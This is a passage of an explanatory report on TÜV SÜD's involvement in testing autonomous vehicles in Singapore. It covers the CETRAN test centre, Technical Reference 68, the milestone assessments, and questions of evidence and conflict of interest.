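# TÜV SÜD and the testing of autonomous vehicles in Singapore

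## Who tests autonomous vehicles in Singapore, and what part does TÜV SÜD play?

In an autonomous vehicle (AV), an automated system does the driving. The Land Transport Authority (LTA), Singapore's government agency for roads and public transport, decides whether an AV may use public roads. It relies on the Centre of Excellence for Testing & Research of Autonomous Vehicles – NTU (CETRAN), at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), for the tests behind that decision. When CETRAN was launched in August 2016, the LTA named the German testing company TÜV SÜD among its collaborators. TÜV SÜD later helped to write Singapore's national guidelines for AVs, Technical Reference 68 (TR 68). CETRAN assesses the vehicles, and no known document shows TÜV SÜD doing so.

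Vehicle automation is usually graded on the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale, from Level 0 to Level 5. According to a footnote in the Land Transport Authority's *Singapore Develops Provisional National Standards to Guide Development of Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), the driver must watch the road and perform driving tasks up to Level 2. At Level 3 the driver may stop watching in some situations, such as on a highway, but must still intervene. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself without human help in limited scenarios, and a Level 5 vehicle does so in all scenarios. The footnote uses "fully autonomous", the term for the vehicles that TR 68 covers, only for Levels 4 and 5. In *Main Challenges in Deploying Autonomous Fleets* (2024), CETRAN's programme director, Niels de Boer, gives Level 4 as the working assumption for Singapore's trials.

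A Level 4 system is designed to work only on certain roads and within certain speeds, weather and other conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. A shuttle that drives itself well around a polytechnic campus may still be unfit for an expressway, so a good test result in one place does not automatically carry over to another. During trials, a trained safety operator usually rides along to watch the vehicle and take over when needed.

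A developer has an obvious interest in whether its vehicle can do without that person, and a customer who has already ordered a fleet may have one too. This is the reason for third-party assessment, in which an organisation that is neither the developer nor the customer checks the vehicle. Such checks are TÜV SÜD's business. It began in 1866 as an association for inspecting steam boilers and is now what the trade calls a testing, inspection and certification body.

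Its work for Motional, a robotaxi developer based in Boston, is an example of these assessments. According to TÜV SÜD's *AV Permit for Motional* (2021), the assessment took 18 months and covered vehicle safety, cybersecurity and functional safety, which means protection against harm from faults in electrical and electronic systems. The service includes inspections, vehicle tests, driving trials in real and simulated scenarios, and a review of the design documents. Motional received an "AV Permit" for driverless test runs by part of its fleet in Las Vegas. Despite its name, the permit is a commercial product of TÜV SÜD. Motional chose to be assessed, as American law did not require any third-party assessment before such tests.

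*Autonomous Vehicles*, the Land Transport Authority's current guide for applicants, requires every AV in Singapore to undergo a safety assessment at CETRAN's test centre before it is deployed on the roads. Operators must also carry insurance against injury and damage to others, and fit a "blackbox" recorder whose data investigators can use after an incident.

### CETRAN and its test track

The LTA, NTU and JTC, the state developer of industrial estates, launched CETRAN on 1 August 2016 because no international standard for testing AVs existed. Singapore therefore had nothing to measure a vehicle against before letting it into ordinary traffic, the LTA explained in a press release, *Launch of CETRAN and Test Circuit at CleanTech Park* (2016), now archived by the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). In a conference presentation, the Land Transport Authority (2017) noted that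 four organisations already had approval by early 2017 to try out vehicles in one-north, a research and business district. It added that CETRAN would also help the government draft the regulations under which AVs could eventually operate.

At the opening of the test track in November 2017, Khaw Boon Wan, then transport minister, argued that the biggest challenge was fitting the technology safely into the places where people live, not developing it (*Opening Address by Minister Khaw Boon Wan at CETRAN*). He said the regulation and town planning needed for this were at a very early stage everywhere. He also said some in the industry believed Level 5 was ten years away.

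Under its agreement with the LTA, NTU was to operate CETRAN for five years, during which it would lead the research, run the test circuit and evaluate prototypes. According to the 2016 release in MDDI's archive, a prototype had to cope with Singapore's traffic rules, driver behaviour, road design and tropical climate. A foreign certificate, if one had existed, would have shown little about how a prototype handled these conditions. Developers could also use the circuit for their own work while they prepared to meet CETRAN's standards.

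The Malay Mail (2016) reported initial plans for a 3.2 km track on 1.8 hectares and a 500-square-metre centre near the NTU campus. The track opened on 22 November 2017, and the LTA now gives its size as two hectares. The track copies common elements of Singapore's roads, with their traffic schemes and infrastructure. It also has a rain simulator and a flood zone, which would be unusual at a test site in Germany. Heavy rain affects an AV's braking and also makes it harder for the vehicle to find its way, because its cameras and laser sensors work less well in a downpour.

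The LTA installed seven 360-degree cameras around the site. They stream footage to a system called OLIVE at the agency's traffic control centre, where staff can combine it with data from the vehicles to judge whether an AV is ready for public use, according to MDDI's *NTU, LTA and JTC Unveil Singapore's First Autonomous Vehicle Test Centre* (2017). The regulator can therefore observe the tests without relying on the developer's logs or NTU's reports. Six developers had booked the track for its first six months, according to Just Auto's *Singapore opens autonomous driving centre*. One was nuTonomy, a start-up that planned to launch driverless taxis in Singapore the following year.

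The two-hectare track cannot reproduce every road layout and traffic situation that a vehicle will meet, so CETRAN also tests in simulation, on a computer model of Singapore's traffic. According to NTU's *Centre of Excellence for Testing & Research of Autonomous Vehicles*, engineers test the most critical functions physically and also use these tests to check that the simulation is correct. If a vehicle brakes on the track as the model predicted, there is more reason to believe the model's results for the many variations that engineers will not stage.

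The five-year agreement would have run out in 2021. No announcement of a successor agreement is known, but the work continued. In 2024 de Boer still listed testing for the LTA and operating the track among CETRAN's tasks, and the LTA's current guide directs applicants there. NTU's energy research institute, ERI@N, leads the centre. Neither the university's page nor the LTA's guide gives the terms or end date of that role.

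De Boer counts CETRAN as a third-party verifier, which is accurate in that it neither builds nor buys the vehicles, but it is less detached than the term suggests. His slides also list supporting AV developers and leading the technical work on Singapore's guidelines among its duties, so the same centre helps write the rules, assists applicants and tests their vehicles. This overlap may be hard to avoid in a country with few specialists, and a commercial certifier is also tied to the developer, who is its client. The main safeguard in Singapore is that the LTA makes the final decision, using CETRAN's test report and recommendation as one of several grounds.

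According to the same slides, driving a vehicle around a track, once a fair way to verify it, is no longer enough for an outside examiner of AVs. De Boer thinks an assessor needs direct knowledge of a system's internals to verify its cybersecurity, and traditional automotive techniques cannot check machine learning. He adds that traffic behaviour is too complex to capture in mathematics. An examiner must therefore look into the developer's data and working processes as well as the vehicle. TÜV SÜD sells services in functional safety and cybersecurity, so a new test centre would have had good reason to want its advice.

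### The evidence for TÜV SÜD's partnership

The only government evidence for a partnership between TÜV SÜD and CETRAN is one sentence in the 2016 launch release, held in MDDI's archive. The LTA wrote that, during the five-year agreement, NTU would collaborate with international testing bodies, research institutions and industry partners on global standards and test requirements. It gave four examples: TÜV SÜD, the carmaker BMW, the Dutch applied-research organisation TNO, and TUM CREATE, a research venture that NTU shares with the Technical University of Munich.

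That sentence is good evidence because it comes from the agency that set up CETRAN, but it covers only a partnership on standards and test requirements, which is between TÜV SÜD and the university, not the government. According to the same release, NTU is responsible for evaluating vehicles. The sentence is also a statement of intention, made on the day of the launch, about a period that ended in 2021.

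The other organisations on the 2016 list are better documented. TNO signed a research collaboration agreement with CETRAN in 2017, as the Singapore motoring magazine Torque reported. When the track opened that November, CETRAN signed partnership agreements with four more organisations, namely the traffic-planning firm PTV, Britain's National Physical Laboratory, the chipmaker NXP and a company called Diamond Energy. The LTA's release on the opening, in MDDI's archive, also mentions Siemens and the French research institute SystemX as industry partners, in a passage on research topics that include the independent verification of AVs by computer simulation. The release does not mention TÜV SÜD, although such verification is close to its own business. This omission proves little, since the LTA named Siemens and SystemX only as examples, but no agreement like TNO's is known for TÜV SÜD.

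TÜV SÜD's own accounts give the company a larger role. In July 2017 Eley Querner, a vice president at TÜV SÜD's digital centre in Singapore, presented its AV work in *Contribution of TUV SUD To the Adoption of Connected and Automated Driving* (Querner, 2017), a set of slides published by the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. One slide sorts the company's projects under four headings, and CETRAN appears under all but the one for work for carmakers and their suppliers. The other three are developing a framework for testing and certification, pilot projects (where CETRAN is the urban example), and consulting on regulations and standards. The slide gives no further detail about these entries. The CETRAN track opened four months later, so the mention of urban pilots probably describes plans or early discussions more than completed tests.

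In the magazine that accompanied its 2017 annual report, TÜV SÜD called itself a "strategic partner to the Singaporean government" in CETRAN. That description was the company's own, whereas the LTA had described TÜV SÜD's work with NTU as one of several collaborations. The magazine mentions CETRAN together with PEGASUS, a German research project on automated highway driving, and describes both as attempts to define a framework for the technology. The company and the LTA agree that the work concerned how to test autonomous vehicles rather than testing particular ones.

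Later mentions are shorter. The Motional press release of April 2021 includes CETRAN in a list of international development projects in which TÜV SÜD "is involved". An earlier company statement, which ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International carried, has nearly the same sentence. Both use a stock paragraph, so they count as one piece of evidence. That evidence is weak, because such paragraphs tend to stay in use after the projects they describe have ended.

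Stronger evidence comes from February 2023, when Christian Gnandt, who led TÜV SÜD's automated driving business, told Fleet Logistics that the company was working with CETRAN on regulation and on the functional safety of AVs in cities (*TÜV SÜD says gaining passenger trust is key to autonomous vehicle development*, 2023). This is the latest known claim that the two were working together. Gnandt used the present tense for this work but described PEGASUS as finished, which suggests he chose the tense deliberately. If he was right, the collaboration outlasted the original five-year agreement.

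Neither the LTA nor NTU is known to have confirmed that. In its current guide, the LTA credits the assessments to itself and CETRAN, with contributions from the Traffic Police, and does not mention TÜV SÜD. NTU's page on the centre names no outside partners. None of the statements from either side mentions a contract, a report or test procedure that TÜV SÜD and CETRAN wrote together, or an end date for the collaboration.

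The one place where CETRAN and TÜV SÜD certainly met is the working group for TR 68. The Land Transport Authority (2021) lists both CETRAN and TÜV SÜD's regional subsidiary among the 28 organisations whose experts sat in the group, and TÜV SÜD's *Corporate Presentation* (2020) also reports that the company helped draft the guidelines. Since CETRAN was the technical lead on that document, the partnership with CETRAN and the work on TR 68 may be largely the same thing. That would fit Gnandt's description, regulation and functional safety, and explain why no separate product of the partnership has appeared. This is an inference, and private advice to the centre may have left no public trace.

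### TÜV SÜD's other work in Singapore

TÜV SÜD was well established in Singapore before CETRAN existed. In 2006 it bought PSB Corporation, a local testing and certification company whose initials are still in the name of its subsidiary, TÜV SÜD PSB. In March 2016, five months before CETRAN launched, TÜV SÜD opened a Digital Service Centre of Excellence with the Singapore Economic Development Board, the agency that seeks foreign investors. MediaBUZZ's *TÜV SÜD Digital Service Centre of Excellence* (2016) put the planned investment at more than S$40 million over three years and the expected staff at more than 50. The centre was the company's first operational one of this type outside its German headquarters.

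That sum covers more than self-driving vehicles. Querner's 2017 slides show AVs as one of eight fields for the centre, alongside hospitals, lifts, railways, sensors, buildings, factories and a platform for connected devices. The slides repeat the money and staff figures from the opening, but do not show how much of either went to AVs. When TÜV SÜD (2018) presented its annual results, the Singapore project it highlighted was the Smart Industry Readiness Index, which manufacturers use to measure how far they have digitalised their plants.

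By then the company had begun building larger premises to bring its Singapore offices and laboratories together on one site. It opened this S$100 million regional hub on 8 September 2021, with Heng Swee Keat, then deputy prime minister, as guest of honour. The Economic Development Board's *TÜV SÜD inaugurates 100mil regional hub in Singapore* describes a seven-storey building of about 18,900 square metres in the International Business Park.

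At the opening, TÜV SÜD (2021) also announced partnerships in sustainability and in digital trust, the Singapore industry's term for confidence that digital systems and data are secure, reliable and properly governed. The digital trust partnership made it a founding member of the Digital Trust Committee at SGTech, the trade association of the country's technology companies. Digital trust matters for AVs because they depend on software and data links that an attacker could reach, but it applies equally to banks, hospitals and online shops. As an industry committee, it has no say in which vehicles the LTA allows on the roads.

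The company's newest investment is even less related to transport. In September 2026, TÜV SÜD opened a Global Decarbonisation Centre of Excellence in Singapore to help companies measure, report and verify their carbon emissions.

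## What does Technical Reference 68 ask for, and what did TÜV SÜD contribute?

Enterprise Singapore, the national standards body, published TR 68 on 31 January 2019 as provisional guidance for the companies that develop and run fully autonomous vehicles. A revised edition followed in 2021. The four parts of TR 68 cover driving behaviour, safety, cybersecurity and data. TÜV SÜD had experts in the working groups for the last three.

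### A provisional guideline

A Technical Reference is quicker to write than a Singapore Standard and carries less authority. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore Standards* describes it as a fast-track document for subjects where industry urgently needs specifications and no reference standard exists. It skips the full consensus process, which could take so long that the result no longer suited the market. It is therefore provisional for up to three years, and users' experience should improve it before it can become a Singapore Standard. According to the guide from CoRE-SDO, the secretariat for the country's health standards, a Technical Reference usually takes six to twelve months to develop and stays valid for at most five years, while a Singapore Standard usually takes one to two years and can last for ten.

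TR 68 is not law, as the lawyers Jaryl Lim and Thomas Hufnagel note in *Autonomous Driving in Singapore*, an article for the German business association OAV, though they expected the guidelines to become a basis for legislation eventually. The binding rules come from the Road Traffic Act, which Parliament amended in February 2017 so that the LTA could set and change requirements for AV trials as problems emerged. Those amendments apply from SAE Level 3 upwards, whereas TR 68 covers only Levels 4 and 5. The LTA could presumably still require a developer to follow parts of TR 68 as a condition of its authorisation.

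Four working groups, one for each subject, wrote the first edition in about a year. Their members came from the AV industry, research institutes, universities and government agencies, and also consulted experts overseas. The Land Transport Authority called this an industry-led effort, which it and the standards bodies supported. Companies that would later have to satisfy the assessors therefore helped write TR 68. One was Aptiv, an American developer, whose chief operating officer for autonomous mobility said it would make it easier to bring AVs to market in Singapore.

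### The four parts

The full text is on sale, and readers can read Technical References for free at the National Library and most public libraries, according to Enterprise Singapore's *What are standards?*. The official online summaries give the scope of each part but few of its detailed clauses.

Under Part 1, on basic behaviour, a developer should be able to show that its vehicle interprets signs, markings and signals correctly, interacts safely with other vehicles, and communicates with its passengers and the people around it. When the first edition came out, Torque reported that it also set expectations for AVs' speed and the distance between them.

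One provision concerns conflicting rules. Suppose a lorry has broken down in front of an AV, and a solid line forbids crossing into the next lane. A human driver would probably check for traffic and edge around the lorry. The AV may wait behind it indefinitely unless someone has set an order of priority for the rules beforehand. Singapore Standards eShop's *TR 68-1:2021* (2021) describes a proposal to develop and keep refining a "rulebook" for such conflicts, together with a database of scenarios for validating vehicles. The summary also mentions guidance for when a vehicle is not capable of following a rule. Part 1 does not cover route planning, the design of displays and controls, or ways of signalling to pedestrians beyond a vehicle's normal equipment, such as its lights and horn.

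Part 2, on safety, applies to the companies behind a vehicle as well as the vehicle itself. According to Singapore Standards eShop's *TR 68-2:2021* (2021), the developer, the system integrator and the operator should be competent organisations, with qualified staff and a suitable quality management system. The developer must also set safety goals and show that the system is safe within its operational design domain. A vehicle that performs well in a demonstration could still fall short of Part 2 if its maker had no reliable process for controlling design changes.

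Part 3 sets out a framework for assessing cybersecurity. Singapore Standards eShop's *TR 68-3:2021* (2021) lists three areas of focus: the assessment approach, the identification of "attack surfaces" and threat scenarios, and a method for security testing. An attack surface is any point where an intruder could enter the system, such as a wireless link, and a threat scenario describes what the intruder might do from there. The developer has to identify both before anyone can test the defences sensibly.

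Part 4 standardises the types and formats of vehicle data. It is meant for passenger and goods services that use vehicles equivalent to those in Singapore's driving-licence Classes 3 and 4, which range from cars to heavy vehicles. Singapore Standards eShop's *TR 68-4:2021* (2021) includes provisions on the data that an AV's storage system must record while the automation is driving, and on using such data to keep improving safety. Part 4 does not prescribe the syntax for exchanging data between systems, so two companies that record the same items may still need to agree on how to send them to each other.

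### What changed in 2021

The revision ran from March 2020 to July 2021. It affected all four parts, according to the Land Transport Authority's *Enhanced National Standards for the Safe Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles in Singapore* (2021). For Part 1, the working groups added guidelines on interacting with other road users and updated those on changing lanes, overtaking and approaching pedestrian crossings. They also added special situations, partly so that passengers would know what was happening around them.

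Part 2 gained guidance that developers should define rules in advance for what happens when a vehicle detects a faulty component that might affect safety. These rules help determine whether the vehicle can safely keep operating or needs maintenance before it goes out again. Part 2 also gained its first guidance on how developers build and apply machine learning.

The most important change for testing companies was in Part 3, where the revised assessment framework includes an independent third-party assessment of the AV's cybersecurity. The revision also strengthened the principle of security by design, under which engineers plan for attacks from early in development. The additions to Part 4 were mostly about connecting services, with new formats for charging stations, electronic tolls and transit stops.

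### Gaps in the behaviour guidelines

Two years after the revision, *Behaviour Description Database for AVs in Singapore* (Garcia Guerra, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found that Part 1 still left assessors and developers with different ideas of how an AV should behave. The study combined Part 1 with the handbooks for Singapore's two driving-theory tests, Basic Theory of Driving and Final Theory of Driving. Part 1 draws on these handbooks, which set out the traffic rules for human drivers.

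Comparing the three texts gave the researchers a first view of where guidelines for AVs were missing. The comparison was less useful for finding conflicting rules, because a conflict often becomes visible only in a particular traffic situation. The researchers therefore selected situations from CETRAN's experience of assessing vehicles, examined what the guidelines implied in each, and proposed additional behaviour characteristics and guidelines for these situations.

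Garcia Guerra and colleagues also suggested that future editions of Part 1 include a sample set of reference situations, with clearer requirements for what an AV should do in them. This would help both assessors and developers. A human examiner can rely on a learner's common sense where the handbook is vague, but a developer has to program the expected behaviour, and so needs to know it before the test. Cases from past assessments show where vehicles and assessors have already had difficulty, but they may miss problems that appear only when AVs reach busier roads.

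### TÜV SÜD's part in the work

TÜV SÜD announced its involvement in April 2019. Verpraet (2019), in *TÜV SÜD announces involvement in Singapore AV standards development*, reported that it had contributed expertise to "three of the four working groups", those on operational and functional safety, cybersecurity, and vehicular data. Company slides titled *TÜV SÜD / HAD at a glace* (Salzberger, 2021) list the same three. TÜV SÜD did not claim to have been in the group on vehicle behaviour, which wrote the part that the 2023 study examined.

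This account of the division of labour comes from TÜV SÜD's own statements. The Land Transport Authority's list for the 2021 revision includes the company's regional subsidiary but does not show which working group each organisation joined, so it is unclear whether TÜV SÜD stayed in the same three. None of these sources names the company's experts or credits it with a particular clause, so it is not known how much it influenced the text.

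TÜV SÜD's collaboration with CETRAN also produced work outside TR 68. Two TÜV SÜD employees, Martin Slavík and Eley Querner, wrote a paper on how to assess AVs, together with researchers from TNO and NTU, including de Boer of CETRAN. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues, 2021) stated that CETRAN would use the method to support the LTA's decisions on road approval. The paper refers to a 2018 edition of an international safety standard as forthcoming, so it probably predates the first edition of TR 68.

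Besides functional safety, the paper covers two other kinds. Safety of the intended functionality concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as direct sunlight blinding a camera or a radar registering an object that is not there. Behavioural safety concerns what the developer has programmed the vehicle to do, including whether it follows traffic rules. According to the paper, there were no known behavioural safety requirements for Level 4 vehicles in complex cities, and it aimed to help define them for Singapore. TÜV SÜD staff therefore did some work on driving behaviour, even though the company was not in that TR 68 group.

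The proposed assessment starts with a review of the developer's safety case, the documents that explain how the design keeps the vehicle safe. A vehicle that fails this review goes no further. Meanwhile, researchers collect data from real traffic and break the recorded situations into elementary events. A car cutting in front of the AV, for example, might be described by two parameters, its speed and the gap it leaves. With enough recordings, they can estimate how often different values of each parameter occur. They then sample new combinations from these distributions, favouring the rare and dangerous ones at the extremes.

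Assessors keep the scenarios that are critical for the vehicle and add tests in which components fail. They run all of these in simulation, with numerical thresholds for passing, and repeat some on a test track and on real roads. The authorities then receive a safety report with a recommendation. After approval, the developer has to keep uploading driving data. The authorities use this data to monitor the vehicle, and new situations from it are added to the database.

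Ploeg and colleagues argued that this would give statistically relevant results in a fairly short time, which conventional road testing could not. Their argument depends on recordings that, at this early stage, would have to come mainly from human-driven cars, and they acknowledged that people may drive differently around AVs. The simulation must also reproduce the vehicle's sensors and software accurately. The paper sets out a method and reports no results from testing a vehicle, so it shows that TÜV SÜD helped design an assessment, not that it carried one out.

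### A tester among the authors

TÜV SÜD sells the kind of assessment that TR 68 encourages, and a guideline that calls for independent cybersecurity assessment enlarges the market for such services. Salzberger's slides, which mention TÜV SÜD's role in the guidelines, also advertise the AV Permit, the service that Motional bought, as a way to "close the regulatory gap" and as a basis for decisions by official bodies. The service overlaps with TÜV SÜD's advice in Singapore on functional safety and cybersecurity.

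The concern about a conflict of interest is an inference from these facts, as no published criticism of TÜV SÜD's role is known. The government was also open about wanting the industry to benefit. In the 2019 announcement from the Land Transport Authority and its partners, Choy Sauw Kook of Enterprise Singapore said TR 68 would help build up testing, inspection and certification companies as well as start-ups.

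The mixed membership of the working groups is the main safeguard. The 2021 list includes Motional and ST Engineering, which develop AVs and would have to pay for any assessment, and two public transport operators, SBS Transit and SMRT. The Traffic Police and the Cyber Security Agency also had experts in the groups. So did competitors of TÜV SÜD, including UL and Singapore Test Services, which would have had reason to object to a clause that favoured one company.

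This protection is limited because competing testers all gain from more testing, and a Technical Reference does not go through the full consensus process that might bring in more outsiders. Members of the groups also had close ties. TÜV SÜD announced Motional's permit in April 2021, while both companies were contributing to the revision.

Even so, developers have a stake in the test results, which is a reason for the third-party clause whatever TÜV SÜD's interests. TR 68 cannot legally compel anyone to buy an assessment, and the official summaries do not reserve the work for any company. A more plausible risk is that detailed requirements might resemble one member's existing procedures, giving that member an early advantage. Comparing the full text with the AV Permit's procedures would help show whether they do, but no such comparison is known.

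### Influence and current review

The Land Transport Authority reported that more than 200 enterprises had accessed TR 68 by September 2021. It also said the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was referring to TR 68 in developing ISO 37181, a standard on transport by autonomous vehicles on public roads. TÜV SÜD had suggested in 2019 that TR 68 could become a blueprint for international standards. ISO's use of TR 68 is a modest step in that direction, since drafters can consult a document without adopting its requirements.

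The Civil Aviation Authority of Singapore's *Guidance on the Use of Autonomous Vehicles at the Airside* (2025) states that airport operators should meet Part 3 of TR 68 and two international cybersecurity standards for AVs in the restricted area where aircraft and ground vehicles move. This is still guidance, but operators can use such circulars to show that they comply with aviation law.

The same document lists TR 68 as a whole among its references. It also contains driving rules. For example, an AV should signal at least three seconds before it begins to change lanes. CAAS does not attribute these rules to TR 68, so they are not evidence of what Part 1 contains. The document also asks airport operators to check for a vehicle safety inspection certificate from an accredited assessment body, but does not name any company.

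Under the five-year limit that CoRE-SDO describes, the 2021 edition of TR 68 would have been due for replacement or another decision in 2026. In May 2026, Alex Yeo, a member of parliament, asked whether the government would improve TR 68 or introduce formal standards for AI decision-making before the first commercial AVs were deployed on the roads. The acting transport minister, Jeffrey Siow, answered in the Ministry of Transport's *LTA's Quantifiable Safety Metrics and AV Standards Governing AI Decision-Making* (2026) that TR 68 was under review and that deployments would meanwhile continue under the existing authorisation regime. He gave no completion date for the review and did not commit to a separate standard for AI.

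Singapore Standards eShop's *Draft TR 68-3:2021*, an undated notice about Part 3, indicates that a review would extend the scope to AVs on pedestrian and shared paths, and to teleoperation and remote assistance, in which a person helps the vehicle from elsewhere. Covering remote operation would be a substantial addition for cybersecurity, because an attacker who took over the link to a remote operator might be able to interfere with a vehicle that had nobody on board to stop it. No new edition is known to have appeared by early December 2026.

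## How does a vehicle pass Singapore's "driving test"?

The "driving test" is a series of assessments that can take a vehicle from a closed track to driverless service on one approved route. CETRAN runs the milestone tests and reports the results to the LTA, which decides what the vehicle may do next. Every vehicle bound for public roads starts with Milestone 1 (M1), a track test of basic manoeuvres. Vehicles without a strong record elsewhere may also have to pass a harder test, Milestone 2 (M2). Before any vehicle can run without a safety operator on board, it must pass a deployment readiness assessment on the roads where it will work.

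### Applying for a trial

An applicant first proposes the exact area for its trial and classifies it as public road or public path, since different laws cover the two. It then applies to the LTA. De Boer's 2024 slides list the questions a proposal has to answer. The project should fit the country's transport strategy. The applicant should also want to deploy it more widely in Singapore, so a developer that only wanted to test a product for another market would have a weak case. The applicant must also define the test scenarios and the limits of the trial, and deal with the major foreseeable risks.

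The LTA's approval comes with conditions. In *AVT Expo Interview* (Verpraet, 2019), De Boer said the licence specified a geofenced area (a mapped area the vehicle may not leave), the permitted hours and weather, and the need for a safety driver. After each further milestone, the LTA would issue a new licence with a larger area and fewer restrictions. The vehicle also needs its data recorder and insurance. De Boer said one of his two main challenges was convincing insurers that the tests made driverless trials safe enough to cover.

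Once the Land Transport Authority (LTA) has registered the vehicle and approved the trial, the company follows one of two tracks. Under the LTA's current guide, the "deployable" track is only for companies with a viable use for the vehicle and realistic plans for that use. The vehicle model must also have a strong record in similar work, built up by several vehicles over at least a year. Other vehicles take the "developmental" track, on which the safety operator stays on board throughout.

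This division is fairly new. In 2024 de Boer noted that past vehicles had been local products, which matured during their trials, and asked how Singapore should handle vehicles already proven overseas. The deployable track appears to be the answer. According to AFMA, an Australasian association of fleet managers, de Boer told reporters at a briefing on 25 September, evidently in 2025, that the vehicles then being evaluated were all from abroad.

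### Milestone 1 and supervised trials

M1 takes place on CETRAN's closed circuit. AFMA reported that the vehicle has to stop for moving and stationary obstacles, and that the test also covers manual takeovers and emergency stops. De Boer said foreign vehicles quite often failed to recognise the small turning arrows on Singapore's traffic lights, which many other countries do not have. Most countries also lack the yellow boxes that mark parts of Singapore's junctions.

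A vehicle that passes M1 may begin trials in a small testbed with a safety driver. It carries a sticker marking it as a trial vehicle, and a yellow beacon blinks while the automation is driving. On the deployable track, the company also demonstrates the vehicle on its intended route while the LTA and the Traffic Police watch.

The Traffic Police once had a larger role in the testing. In November 2018, Lam (2018), an LTA director, wrote in *Autonomous vehicles must pass safety test before being allowed in trial areas* that the LTA and the Traffic Police jointly administered the first safety assessment at CETRAN's site. Its content was much the same as now, covering basic manoeuvres and a safe stop for an obstacle. By April 2019, de Boer described CETRAN as carrying out the milestone tests on the LTA's behalf. The Traffic Police still help to shape the assessments, but the LTA's guide no longer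 lists them as an examiner. Lam also wrote that every AV needed a safety driver at all times, a rule that the LTA can now lift for a vehicle that completes the deployable track.

### Milestone 2 and the problem of simulation

M2 is for developmental vehicles that will face heavy traffic or complicated junctions. It has four parts: a document review, simulation, advanced manoeuvres on the closed circuit, and a road test. The Land Transport Authority's *Look Ma, No Hands!* (2021) adds that the milestone tests include driving at night and in wet weather. A vehicle that passes M2 can undergo trials in a complex environment, but still needs a safety operator.

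De Boer's slides illustrate the difference in standard between M1 and M2 with a vehicle that has to slow down and stop. In M1, the vehicle brakes when it reaches the zone in which it detects the hazard. In M2, it first slows gently, as a driver does by lifting a foot from the accelerator, which gives it more time to respond and lets it brake less sharply. Both therefore test whether the vehicle stops, but M2 also tests whether it anticipates that it may have to.

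The simulation is hard for an outsider to check because the developer usually controls the computer model of its own vehicle. *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (2020), a general proposal rather than a description of M2, assumes that the applicant runs many of the tests in its own simulation. An assessor without access to the models carries out its own physical tests and weighs the results together with those from the applicant's simulations and physical tests.

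CETRAN uses track tests to check a simulation. A mismatch between the two is a clear warning, but a match is weaker evidence that the simulation is accurate, because a simulation can reproduce braking on a dry road correctly but not a camera's view in heavy rain.

Under the method that Ploeg and colleagues wrote for CETRAN, a vehicle must meet certain thresholds in simulation before it goes on to the physical tests. The paper does not specify the thresholds, and it is not known how closely M2 follows the method.

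### Milestone 3 and the deployment readiness assessment

Milestone 3 (M3) was meant to be the last step. De Boer said a pass would allow trials in a complex environment without a safety driver, or with one with only limited control. In the Ministry of Transport's *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Update on LTA's Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), S Iswaran, then transport minister, said the LTA was still developing the test and would adjust it as the technology progressed.

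Some requirements existed by 2024. De Boer's slides cite a numbered M3 document that requires the developer to have an internal cybersecurity assessor who does not report to the development team. The slides also contain a cybersecurity checklist that refers to Part 3 of TR 68 and to American, British and European guidance. For example, the developer must document the vehicle's attack surfaces and the measures that protect them. TR 68 is voluntary, but CETRAN was evidently drawing on it for questions to ask developers.

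The LTA's current guide does not mention M3. Instead, a vehicle on the deployable track must pass three more stages after M1 and the demonstration. In the document review, the company shows how it will manage the operation. The remote operations assessment covers the company's ability to supervise and assist the vehicle remotely, including its equipment, set-up and procedures. In the final stage, the deployment readiness assessment, the vehicle drives its approved route for a period to gather data on its performance, with an operator on board to intervene if necessary.

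Siow told Parliament in May 2026 that a vehicle must meet measures of technical performance and public acceptance at two stages, before it takes passengers and, eventually, before it runs driverless. According to the Ministry of Transport, these measures include covering "sufficient distance" on the actual route without intervention by the safety operator. The vehicle must also handle the traffic scenarios that arise within its authorised area.

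AFMA's account of the 2025 briefing gives more detail on what appear to be the same two stages. In the first, assessors look at how the vehicle copes with traffic and weather, how it behaves around other vehicles, and whether it prompts its operator when it should. In the second, the operator may use only the emergency stop button. This stage also covers remote operation, communications, fallback control, maintenance, staff training and cybersecurity. The LTA's guide lists some of these checks as separate steps, so the exact division is uncertain.

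A vehicle with a strong record abroad goes from M1 to the readiness assessment without taking M2. Before a developmental vehicle can run without an on-board operator, it must pass M2 and keep a good record for a fixed period, and its developer must present a viable use for it. It then joins the deployable track and takes the readiness assessment too. The second stage of the readiness assessment seems to have replaced M3, although there is no known announcement that M3 was withdrawn.

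The shorter route is reasonable if performance abroad predicts performance in Singapore, but the trouble with turning arrows shows that it only partly does. The readiness assessment compensates by testing the vehicle on the roads it will use. The required distance is therefore important, but the government has not published it. Yeo asked for the specific standards, but Siow's answer contained no figures. The LTA has also not said how it measures public acceptance, what counts as an intervention, or how long a vehicle must keep a good record after M2.

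If interventions occur independently and at a constant rate, a vehicle that drives 3,000 km without one could still need one about every 1,000 km, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would have to drive about 30,000 km without an intervention to show, with the same confidence, that it needs one less than once in 10,000 km. A short fixed route makes the task easier because the vehicle meets the same junctions repeatedly, but rare events such as a flooded lane may still not occur during the assessment.

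CETRAN has been looking for better measures than distance. In a slide presentation, De Boer asks how to condense a vehicle's data into a few simple metrics that would justify driverless operation. The slides also show a trial method that scores the risk of each encounter with other road users. One demonstration drive averaged 1.6, or "very safe", but peaked at 4.1, or high risk. A count of interventions could miss such a peak if the operator did not step in. It is not known whether the LTA uses these scores in its decisions.

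### How many vehicles have passed

Official pass counts are several years old. One vehicle had passed M2 by 31 March 2022. The Ministry of Transport's *Oral Reply by Senior Minister of State for Finance and Transport* (2023) gives totals of 43 vehicles for M1 and still only one for M2 as of 27 January 2023. Chee Hong Tat, who gave the reply, said AVs needed further development before large-scale use, particularly in perceiving complex city scenes and bad weather. The much lower M2 total fits that judgement, but some developers may never have needed M2 for their trials.

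Later figures measure different things. AFMA reported 104 evaluations, 50 authorised organisations and 19 deployed vehicles at the time of the 2025 briefing. An evaluation does not necessarily end in a pass, and one vehicle may undergo several. By December 2026 the LTA had approved 30 AVs for operation, 24 for passengers and six for logistics and utility work, according to Xinhua's *Singapore's autonomous vehicles travel 189,300 km in first 9 months of 2026* (2026). No newer totals for M1 or M2 are known. Without the number of failures, nobody outside the LTA and CETRAN can tell how demanding the tests are.

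### Tests for public paths

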